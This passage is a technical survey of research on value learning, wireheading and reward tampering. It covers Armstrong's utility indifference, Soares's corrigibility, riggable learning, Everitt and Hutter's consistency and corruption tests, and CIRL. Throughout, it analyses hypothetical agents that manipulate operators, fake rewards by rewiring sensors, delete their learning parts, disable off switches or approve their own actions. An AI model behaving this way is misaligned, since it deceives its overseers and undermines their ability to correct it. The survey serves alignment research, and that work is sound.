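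Christiano said he could not construct a Bayesian agent that would manipulate people in the way Armstrong described. He saw only two ways to produce the behavior, and he thought designers would use neither: specifying directly how the agent should update on its observations, or letting people's values depend on the agent's actions. But Dewey's formula uses the first, since the designer writes $P_2$ by hand. Even if $P_1$ and $P_2$ are consistent at the start, they may become inconsistent as the agent gets better at predicting people and $P_2$ stays the same. The footnote's claim therefore holds if the designer derives both distributions from one model in which people's values do not depend on the agent's actions, but the formula doesn't require this.

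Christiano also pointed out that a single model removes the motive for manipulation even if the model is wrong. A machine that believes people's statements about their values are perfectly reliable also believes that it can't influence those statements, so it won't try. It may still draw terrible conclusions. Armstrong gave the example of a person who reports being happy at gunpoint, from which a machine that assumes people are always rational would infer that the person enjoys being threatened. Armstrong agreed that fixing values before the agent's first action would solve the problem of manipulation, but he had not yet seen a decent proposal for such a model. Christiano accepted that the model would be very hard to specify, and said this difficulty was a more direct criticism of inferring values from behavior.

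The essay *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing any design by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that could rewrite human brains. Suppose the cake agent doesn't know what the programmer will say. If its rule of evidence counts every answer as evidence, even one the agent has produced itself, making the programmer say "death" is worth 3, compared with 2 for asking honestly, so it presses the button. If the rule ignores answers the agent has produced itself, its probabilities stay at 0.5 and pressing is worth only 1.5, so it asks. The essay also proposes that an agent could evaluate its plans with a model in which its actions don't affect how its values are updated. The agent would then have no motive to press the button, but the model would be false, and the essay compares using it to doublethink.

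### Removing the learning or changing the teacher

In 2015, Soares considered a machine that learns from labelled examples how to rate outcomes. Both versions of Cake or Death have counterparts in this machine. Early in training, it gives high ratings to futures full of mechanical dolls that imitate happy people. It predicts that more examples would lower these ratings and that it would then build fewer dolls. As in the naive version, it judges its later behavior by its present ratings, so it may delete the part that learns if it can modify itself. Programmers could try to protect that part from modification, but Soares thought such barriers would be hard to trust once the machine was powerful enough to model itself.

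Soares also described a machine that builds a model of its operator, extracts the operator's preferences from the model, and rates outcomes by those preferences. Without deleting anything, this machine can change the operator into someone whose preferences are easier to satisfy, and it will then give the resulting future a high rating. Forbidding it to affect the operator wouldn't work, because even a simple question affects the person who answers it.

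The problem is harder if the machine helps people decide what they ought to value. Soares imagined a search for moral arguments that people would approve of after hearing them. A very powerful search might find arguments that are invalid but extremely persuasive. Asking the operator to label each argument as valid or invalid would not help, because such an argument could persuade the operator to label it valid.

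Soares called a system "corrigible" if its goals give it no incentive to manipulate or deceive its operators and it doesn't resist correction or shutdown. A value learner isn't automatically corrigible. It learns from the kinds of evidence its learning rule specifies, but it may have reasons to avoid that evidence, produce it artificially or prevent anyone from changing the rule. Soares knew of no complete proposal for a corrigible system.

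### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong could not say how to build an agent that met his stronger condition, so he also offered a cruder design, based on an idea from 2010 that he called utility indifference. He first applied the idea to an off switch. An AI that expects to lose utility when someone turns it off has a reason to disable the switch. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function so that being turned off would be worth exactly as much as continuing. He preferred this to making the AI believe that nobody would ever use the switch, because he thought it risky to give false beliefs to a very intelligent machine.

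The version for learning values has no probabilities over utility functions. The agent maximizes a function $u$ until it receives a signal to maximize another function, $v$. When it switches, it also receives a correction:

$$v \;-\; \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{switch}) \;+\; \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{no switch}).$$

Suppose the agent expects to score 10 under $u$ if it never switches, and 4 under $v$ if it does. Without the correction, an agent that judged the future by its later values would lose 6 by switching, so it would try to block the signal. The correction subtracts the expected 4 and adds the expected 10, so switching is worth 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 on average, the same as not switching. If $v$ were very easy to satisfy and the agent expected to score 50 under it, switching would still be worth 50 − 50 + 10 = 10, so the agent would have no reason to seek the switch either.

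The correction doesn't affect the agent's choices after the switch. By then it is a fixed number, here 6, and adding 6 to every option doesn't change their order. If one action is worth 4 under $v$ and another is worth 2, the totals are 10 and 8, so the agent still picks the action with the higher value under $v$.

To define what would happen without a switch, Armstrong had the signal pass through a random device with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. Before the switch, the agent acts as though the device will block the signal, even though its beliefs remain accurate. This can lead to odd plans. Suppose the agent can gain 3 according to $u$ by acting now or 5 by waiting, but knows it will have switched to $v$ before it can collect the 5. It waits because it plans as though it will keep $u$, then switches to $v$ and gains neither amount.

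Indifference is also weaker than wanting to be corrected. If the agent could raise $u$ by 0.01 by dismantling the signal receiver for its materials, it would do so, because 10.01 is more than 10. Armstrong acknowledged that the agent might not preserve its own updating machinery, and that it might build other agents without any. It would also sacrifice almost anything it would later value for a tiny gain now. Suppose some action raises $u$ by 0.01 but ruins the prospects for $v$, so that the agent expects 0 from $v$ instead of 4. The correction makes up for the whole loss, since 0 − 0 + 10.01 = 10.01, and the agent takes the action. Armstrong said that indifference requires this, because an agent that tried to protect $v$ would no longer be indifferent to the outcome of the switch.

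### Riggable and influenceable learning

Five years later, Armstrong returned to the problem with three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), they studied agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. These reward functions score complete histories, so they are utility functions in Dewey's sense.

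They defined two properties. A learning process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same for every policy. This is close to the simple form of conservation of expected ethics. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent is learning a fact about its environment, so that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $R$ is a reward function, $h$ is a complete history and $\mu$ is a possible environment. The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function goes with that environment. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

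In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier and brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1. Whether the process has either property depends on what the child believes about the parents:

- If both parents are sure to give the same answer, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals the same fact.
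- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child expects a 50% chance of "banker" from either parent. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on whom the child asks.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child is choosing a career, not learning about one.

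A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the reward of 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an unriggable process never makes an agent do this, and that any riggable process would after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

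An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent wins half its games when it tries and can deliberately lose 99% of them, reversing the reward increases its expected score from 0.5 to 0.99.

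Another theorem is that every unriggable process behaves like some uninfluenceable one, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. This is only partly reassuring, because the agent in the uninfluenceable version can be learning about a goal that nobody chose. To make the child's second case uninfluenceable, Armstrong and colleagues had to invent new reward functions. In the environment where both parents say "banker", the new function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

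They also trained simple programs on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent accepts the answer of the first parent it visits and gives the two careers equal weight until then. The "counterfactual" agent pursues the career the mother would name if it went straight to her, which is also the correct goal for both agents.

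| What the agent knows | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Correct score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is equally likely from each parent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
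| Both give the same unknown answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear something it already knows, because the information counts only once the agent hears it. The second row shows the sophisticated Cake or Death problem in a program that found the evasion by trial and error.

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general repair, which Armstrong and colleagues explained with an envelope like Bostrom's. Bostrom had tied the goal to what was written on the paper in the envelope at a particular time. The repair ties it to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what people would have written without it. Hibbard's use of present-day people to rate the future has a similar effect, since later changes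 to those people don't affect the ratings.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants an uninfluenceable one must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including definitions of "asking" and "parent" that are precise enough for a machine. Another drawback of the repair is that the counterfactual excludes useful corrections. If people notice a mistake in their instructions only after watching the agent work, the correction would not be in the envelope they would have written without the agent.

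In the more recent *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) looks for a way to construct goals that accept updates, and calls a goal corrigible if it doesn't give an AI an incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to the goal. The concern is that an AI that has only partly learned the intended goal will often serve that partial goal better by avoiding the rest of its training, as Soares's machine does when it deletes its learning component. The word "proper" matters because an agent that accepted every update would also accept one from a thief. Armstrong likewise wanted his agent to be indifferent only to changes made in the way its program prescribed, and to resist all others.

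## Treating reward as evidence

Armstrong stated the condition a well-behaved value learner should meet, but he didn't know how to build a learner that met it. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter turned a version of his condition into a rule that an agent can check before it acts, in a scheme they called value reinforcement learning (VRL). People control a VRL agent with rewards, as they would a reinforcement learner, but the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximize that function instead of the reward.

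### From a chessboard to an observed reward

The model covers a single action and a single reward. The agent takes an action $a$, which puts the world into a state $s$. As described earlier, the state combines an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, with a delusion $d_s$ that may distort the reward. A person or program called the principal judges the state by the true utility function $u^*$ and sends out an inner reward, $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent never sees this number. It sees the observed reward,

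$$r = d_s(\check r).$$

Suppose a chess judge sends 1 if the agent wins, −1 if it loses and 0 otherwise. While the sensor works normally, $d_s$ leaves each number unchanged and the state is honest. If the agent has rewired the sensor to always report 1, a lost game produces an inner reward of −1 and an observed reward of 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ describes what will happen: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that an action leads to a state, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing a reward there. $C$ describes what is good. It gives each candidate utility function $u$ a starting probability $C(u)$, and these determine how likely each reward would be if it came straight from the true utility function:

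$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u:\,u(s)=r} C(u).$$

After observing a reward, the agent rules out every candidate that would have given the state a different value. It then divides the probabilities of the remaining candidates by $C(r \mid s)$ so that they add up to 1, which gives $C(u \mid s, r)$. This update assumes that nothing changed the reward between the judge and the agent.

### Why the unconstrained agent still cheats

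The value of an action is the utility the agent expects from it, using the probabilities it will have after seeing the reward:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r).$$

An agent that simply picks the action with the highest $V$ behaves like an ordinary reward maximizer. Once it has observed $r$ in state $s$, every remaining candidate gives that state a utility of exactly $r$, so their average is also $r$. The formula shrinks to

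$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r,$$

which is the expected reward. (The proof needs at least one candidate that fits each reward the agent might observe, because otherwise the update would divide by zero.)

Everitt and Hutter illustrated this with an agent that can steer a chess game into a neutral position or a lost one, and can also set its sensor however it likes. It considers two utility functions:

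| Candidate | Starting probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$, which is correct | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$, which favors losing | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses and makes its sensor report 1. Only $u_2$ gives a lost position a utility of 1, so the probability of $u_2$ rises from 1/3 to 1, and the agent values the loss at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both candidates. The agent therefore loses on purpose and fakes the reward, although it initially considered $u_1$ twice as likely. Everitt and Hutter warned that agents learning from people's actions or advice could manipulate their evidence in the same way.

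### Allowing only consistent actions

The agent's own beliefs reveal the trick. In the lost position with the rewired sensor, $B$ gives an observed reward of 1 a probability of 1, because the agent knows what it has done to the sensor. $C$ gives the same reward a probability of only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter call an action consistency-preserving if there is no such gap, meaning that

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

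for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. Their constrained agent uses the same formula for $V$ but chooses only among these actions.

To see what this achieves, consider the average probability that the agent expects to give a candidate $u$ after seeing the reward. Bayes' rule gives

$$\sum_r C(u \mid s,r)\,B(r \mid s) = C(u) \sum_r C(r \mid s,u)\,\frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)}.$$

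For a consistency-preserving action, $B(r \mid s)$ and $C(r \mid s)$ cancel. The term $C(r \mid s,u)$ is 1 for the one reward that $u$ assigns to the state and 0 for all others, so only $C(u)$ is left. The agent can't expect its action to make any candidate more or less likely, which is Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics applied to each state. Putting this result into the formula for $V$ gives the no-wireheading theorem:

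$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

In the chess example, the constrained agent can't choose to lose with a faked reward of 1, because that action fails the test. It can lose without faking the reward, but the expected value of doing so is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral position has a value of 0, so the agent chooses not to lose.

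The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, as the greenhouse controller could learn from its vent test. Everitt and Hutter compared a deluded agent to a person who looks for milk in a fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

Over many steps, an agent would have trouble learning if it maximized expected utility under $C(u)$ directly, the simpler design that the theorem might seem to suggest. If it never updated $C(u)$, it would learn nothing. If it updated $C(u)$ at every step but judged the future by the current $C(u)$, it would have a reason to stop learning, as in the naive Cake or Death problem. The constrained agent avoids this because it judges each future by the probabilities it will have in that future.

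The test also requires less of the designer than the earlier proposals did. Dewey's proposal required the designer to specify which actions spoil which observations. Here the designer only needs to compare two probabilities that the agent can calculate. This works even if the agent's internal representation of the world is as hard to read as a neural network's, because the designer doesn't have to recognize a rewired sensor in it.

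### Matching the two sets of beliefs

The design depends on $B$ and $C$ agreeing in every honest state, because otherwise the test would also reject honest actions. The designer therefore needs starting probabilities $C(u)$ that match the agent's predictions about rewards.

Everitt and Hutter sketched a way to extract the values of $C(u)$ from $B$. The designer finds a few states that are certainly honest, perhaps by running the agent under controlled conditions, and solves for the values that make $B$ and $C$ agree in those states. Suppose that the designer knows the lost position is honest and that the agent predicts a reward of −1 there with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. Only $u_1$ gives −1, so $C(u_1)$ must be 2/3. The neutral position would not help because both candidates give it 0. With $n$ candidates and $k$ possible rewards, the designer needs at least $n/k$ honest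 states.

The designer could instead start from $C(u)$ and construct $B$, but would then have to specify how every state distorts the reward. Everitt and Hutter thought this would be too hard in most settings. A designer who could do it could probably have the agent maximize the inner reward directly.

They tested the first method in a simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor settings. The sensor could report the reward correctly, reverse its sign, always report −3 or always report 3. The simulation had seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The agents could move directly to any state. A reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent recovered $C(u)$ with high precision from two well-chosen honest states. In most configurations of the simulation, it had only honest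 states to choose from.

Everitt and Hutter built the agent's predictions from known probabilities over the ten functions and an exact description of each delusion. The simulation shows that the method works for an agent that has an exact model of its sensor, but it doesn't test whether an agent could learn that model from experience.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis from Hutter's research group the same year, shows a reward maximizer acting over many steps. Aslanides simulated approximations of AIXI in a small grid that contained a source of rewards and a "self-modification" tile. The agent searched for the source until the tile came within its planning range of six steps, then headed straight for the tile. Once it reached the tile, every observation brought the maximum reward, and the agent had no further incentive to do anything useful.

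### What the theorem doesn't rule out

The theorem removes the motive for delusion, but some delusions still pass the test. If the agent's sensor always reports 0 in the neutral position, $B$ and $C$ still agree, because every candidate gives that position 0. Everitt and Hutter also list a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 as consistent in both positions of the chess example. But by their own definition it is inconsistent in the lost position, where the probability of observing 1 is 2/3 under $B$ and 1/3 under $C$.

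If the two candidates were equally likely, the swapped sensor would pass, because the agent would expect 1 and −1 with equal probability with or without the swap. But if the agent lost the game, it would observe 1 when the judge had sent −1, and conclude that it should lose. This mistake does no further harm in a one-action model, but an agent with more games to play would try to lose them.

To deal with such cases, Everitt and Hutter also assumed that an agent with no motive to tamper with a sensor won't do so, arguing that tampering normally takes deliberate effort. The same assumption justifies taking observed rewards at face value. It doesn't cover accidents or tampering by a third party.

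The test also requires exact equality, which an agent with learned, approximate beliefs would rarely achieve. Everitt and Hutter left open how much error the design could tolerate and how to choose the set of candidate utility functions. As the earlier example of $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ showed, a candidate can assign value to delusion itself, and the theorem would not stop an agent from pursuing delusion.

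Better predictions can also cause trouble. Suppose the agent reads the rules of chess and becomes certain that the judge will send −1 for a loss, while $C(u_1)$ stays at 2/3. The two sets of beliefs disagree about an honest loss, so the test forbids it. If the candidates disagreed about every position the agent could reach, the test would leave it with no permitted action. A similar problem arises in Cake or Death, where being able to predict the programmer's answer leads the agent to manipulation instead of paralysis.

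### Rewards that are wrong without tampering

A year later, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and Hutter, with Krakovna and other colleagues, dropped the assumption that rewards are reliable unless the agent interferes with them. They considered every way the observed reward could differ from the true one, including bugs and badly chosen scoring rules. In one of their examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

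Without some assumption about how rewards can go wrong, an agent provably can't learn the true reward from the observed one. Suppose a household robot observes a reward of 1 for standing in the shower, where water may be short-circuiting its sensor, and 0.6 for baking cakes. These rewards may be correct, or each true reward may be 1 minus the observed reward, which would make the shower worth 0 and baking worth 0.4. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the robot can't tell which is true.

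The robot loses 0.4 per day under the second hypothesis if it always stands in the shower, and 0.4 under the first if it always bakes. Dividing its time equally limits the loss to 0.2 under either one. The theorem is that when every reward function and every form of corruption is possible, no policy can have a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst policy.

Knowing that some states give the true reward helps an agent, but Everitt and Krakovna's group showed that even with this guarantee and a limit on the number of corrupt states, an agent that uses Bayes' rule to allow for corruption can still do almost as badly as possible. They recommended giving the agent richer data, in which information about a state can come from other states. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless. The short circuit affects only the reward the robot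 receives in the shower, so it can't corrupt this message.

### The test over many steps

The technical report *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) extended the consistency test to agents that act many times. It separated the agent from a "reward predictor", a component that learns from people's feedback which outcomes are good. In the report's example, an AI runs a city government and learns residents' preferences through a website. The AI discovers that it can submit feedback itself, and soon it approves all of its own actions.

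The "corruption test" compares the probability the reward predictor currently assigns to each possible reward function with the probability the agent expects the predictor to assign later. The agent may follow a plan only if the two are equal for every function. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that residents approve of everything the AI does. If the AI expects its own submissions to raise this probability to 0.9, the plan fails the test.

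Everitt and Hutter proved that the test removes any direct incentive to corrupt the feedback, which means the agent never prefers a plan because of its effect on the reward predictor. The agent may still corrupt the feedback as a side effect of an action it takes for other reasons. If the corrupted feedback rewards that action, the agent may keep repeating it. They also acknowledged that sometimes no plan will pass the test, for example when the agent can predict perfectly what the reward predictor will learn.

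Another option in the report is to combine the agent and the predictor into one system with a single set of beliefs, so that no plan could fail the test. As Christiano had argued, a single model removes the motive for manipulation. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah called the combined agent the "clear winner" and said its only downside was the amount of computation it needs. He was less sure about guarantees of this kind in general, because they depend on how one models the situation. For example, if a person thinks better after a night's sleep, one could say that sleep has changed the person's policy, or that the policy is unchanged and takes tiredness into account.

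### Removing the reason to tamper

According to a note in the 2018 report, the 2019 paper on reward tampering supersedes that report. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues left out the corruption test and did not cite the 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning. They looked for designs in which tampering would not help the agent, instead of forbidding suspicious actions.

They drew each design as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is maximizing. A designer can therefore remove the reason by breaking the chain, however capable the agent is.

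One way to break it is current-reward optimization, which the paper traces to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function installed in the agent at time $t$, and $S_t$ the state of the world. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plans at time $k$ maximizes the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ over future steps, so it can gain by changing later versions of $\Theta$. A current-reward agent maximizes

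$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Like Dewey's agent, it scores the whole future with the function it has now.

Everitt and colleagues compared several designs in a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially favors rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, but the agent can also step on tiles that alter it directly.

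| Agent | Best policy in the grid |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Changes its function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward agent that foresees changes to its function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current-reward agent that ignores future changes | Neither avoids the user nor alters the function itself, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learner that trusts the user | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
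| Counterfactual agent that knows how the user makes corrections | Works out what the user would have chosen, then collects diamonds |

The second and third agents correspond to the realistic and ignorant agents in Everitt and Filan's work on self-modification. The realistic agent protects its reward function from accidents, but also from the user.

The direct learner keeps value reinforcement learning's central idea of treating what people provide as evidence about an unknown reward function, but it handles tampering differently. The 2016 agent used a simple rule of evidence, that the reward equals the true utility, and relied on the consistency test to keep that rule accurate. The direct learner has no such test, so its rule of evidence must describe what tampered data would look like. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this rule from data because it never observes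 the true rewards, so the designer has to supply it, as Dewey's designer had to supply $P_2$.

Even with a good rule, the direct learner may have reason to seek information by unacceptable means, such as forcibly interrogating the user. The guarantees also assume that the agent's reward function or feedback affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails when others can see the agent's goal, as in the case mentioned earlier.

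Researchers still disagree about whether to remove an agent's motive for tampering with its reward or its opportunity to do so. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other reward hacking and argues that preventing it requires systems in which agents neither control their reward signals nor can gain control of them. Everitt and colleagues had doubted that isolating or encrypting the reward process would keep working as agents became more capable. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), which quotes Everitt and Hutter's 2016 description of the problem, notes that in most of this research, exploiting the reward channel is the best policy by the reward the agent is maximizing, so the remaining question is whether the agent will discover it.

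### Screening what an agent learns from

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies current-reward optimization to ordinary machine learning, specifically to agents that train on a store of past experiences. Each experience records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The method treats every new experience as a possible change to the agent's values.

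When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent predicted, the method makes two temporary copies of the agent. It trains one with the new experience and the other without it, then scores both resulting policies by the agent's current estimate of long-term reward. The agent keeps the experience only if training on it doesn't lower the score. Suppose a greenhouse controller finds a button that gives a large reward. If training on that experience would produce a policy that scores 3, and training without it would produce one that scores 8, the controller discards the experience.

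Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. In one grid world, which closely resembles the greenhouse with a delusion box, an agent waters tomatoes, and stepping on a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. Ordinary learners exploited flaws like this, while agents using the new method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the tomato task, however, the researchers gave the method an undeluded model of the world for scoring policies.

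The method also needs some initial experience without reward hacking, which plays much the same role as Everitt and Hutter's honest states. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this experience in versions with the loophole removed. For the robot tasks, random behavior in the original environment was enough, because it rarely triggered the loophole.

Their guarantee depends on how accurate the agent's estimate is. If the estimate is always within $\epsilon$ of the true long-term reward, the agent rejects any experience that would lower the true reward by more than $2\epsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. It could still accept an experience that lowers the true reward by up to $2\epsilon$. An estimate that already overvalues a loophole has a larger error, and the agent may accept experiences that teach it to exploit that loophole.

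## Learning from a human who knows the goal

In value reinforcement learning, a judge who knows the true utility function sends the agent one number at a time. People also reveal what they want through ordinary behavior. A robot that sees someone fill the coffee machine every morning could work out that this person wants coffee, even without receiving a reward. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their Berkeley colleagues modeled this kind of learning as a game between a human who knows the goal and a robot that doesn't.

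### Inferring a goal from behavior

The game builds on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Ng set out in a 2000 paper. Reinforcement learning searches for the behavior that earns the most reward under a given reward function. IRL reverses this by starting with the behavior and searching for reward functions that would make it optimal.

Ng and Russell proved exactly which reward functions qualify. Let $R$ list the reward for each state, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. $P_\pi$ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other under the observed policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ is the same table for an actor who always takes action $a$. The policy is optimal for $R$ if and only if, for every action $a$,

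$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the total discounted reward the actor will collect from each state by carrying on as before. The inequality therefore requires that no other action would, on average, take the actor to a better state.

Many reward functions can usually explain the same observed behavior. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) identified three causes. First, a reward function that gives every state the same reward makes all behavior optimal, so it fits anything the actor does. Second, changing a reward function's units or adding a constant to it doesn't change which behavior is optimal, as with utility functions. Third, a single environment may never make the actor choose between two things it values, so its behavior there can't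 show which it values more.

Amin and Singh illustrated this last cause with a maze in which the actor always takes a shortest path to square $x$. Two explanations fit the observed routes. Only $x$ may be rewarding, or square $y$ may also give a smaller reward, which the actor collects whenever a shortest path to $x$ passes through it. If an experimenter moves the walls so that $x$ is 11 steps away and $y$ only four, and the actor then goes to $y$, $x$ cannot be the only rewarding square.

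An experimenter who could build any environment could recover the whole reward function, apart from its units, in a small number of experiments. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the actor choose between pairs of states. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the actor is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best state, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning from a single environment can be much less accurate. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares with a maximum reward of 10, the best single-environment method had an average error of more than 5 in its worst-estimated square. However, few people would let a household robot control their environment to run such experiments.

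### People who choose badly

IRL also needs an assumption about how behavior reflects values, usually that people choose the best action apart from random errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that human mistakes follow patterns. A program that treats them as random may conclude that someone who smokes every day, and regrets it, values smoking.

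One such pattern is hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, a person divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1 + d$. They prefer \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's \$110 is worth only 110/2 = 55 to them now. They also prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, since 110/32 ≈ 3.44 is more than 100/31 ≈ 3.23. But when the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the \$100.

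Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and this kind of impatience together. In one example, a person eats at a donut store on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian cafe on the other. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe and sometimes gives in to temptation. A program without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for donuts and must treat the trip to the cafe as noise. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar behavior. The participants rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation when someone who had previously favored the cafe headed toward it but ended up at the donut store.

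This approach corrects only for the human mistakes that the designer has included in the program's model. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule. A program that didn't account for young children's lack of self-control would infer that they want fewer treats. Sotala also notes that a drug addict may want a drug and want not to want it, a conflict that a single ranking of choices can't represent.

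People can also make sensible choices based on false information. Soares imagined an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. A machine could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on the operator. If the operator trusts the report, the second option gives the operator more pleasant observations. Most operators would reject it if they knew what had happened, because they care about the friend, not the report. A machine that learned only which observations people like would not learn this.

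### The cooperative game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two further problems with using IRL to give a robot its goal. First, a robot that copies the reward function of a person who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for the person. Second, IRL assumes that the robot only watches. Someone who just makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than someone who also shows it where the spare beans are and lets it ask questions or try for itself.

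Their solution, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game for two players with the same reward function $R$. The function contains an unknown parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the human wants. At the start, chance draws a world state and a value of $\theta$ from a distribution $P_0$ that both players know, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step $t$, both players see the world state $s_t$, the human takes an action $a_t^H$ and the robot takes an action $a_t^R$. Each then sees what the other did, and the world moves to a new state. They try to maximize

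$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right].$$

Both players receive the same reward, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn without the designer adding either as a separate goal. The reward also depends on the state of the world, as Soares's example requires. However, the game assumes that both players can see that state, so it cannot represent someone lying about a hidden friend.

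### What the robot has to remember

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a human and a robot cook together. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato). At each step, each cook prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. The robot can see what is on the counter but doesn't know which recipe the human wants.

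If the human chose ingredients without considering the robot, the robot would face a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a decision problem in which part of the state, here the recipe, is hidden from the agent. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities, together called its belief, after every observation. For example, if the human prepares a tomato, the probability of soup goes up.

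In CIRL the human considers the robot, and may choose the tomato to send it a message. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the game still reduces to a POMDP. The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who instructs both players without knowing the recipe. The coordinator gives the human a rule, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomato if you want soup", and gives the robot an action. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes $\theta$, and the best solution to it is the best pair of policies for the game.

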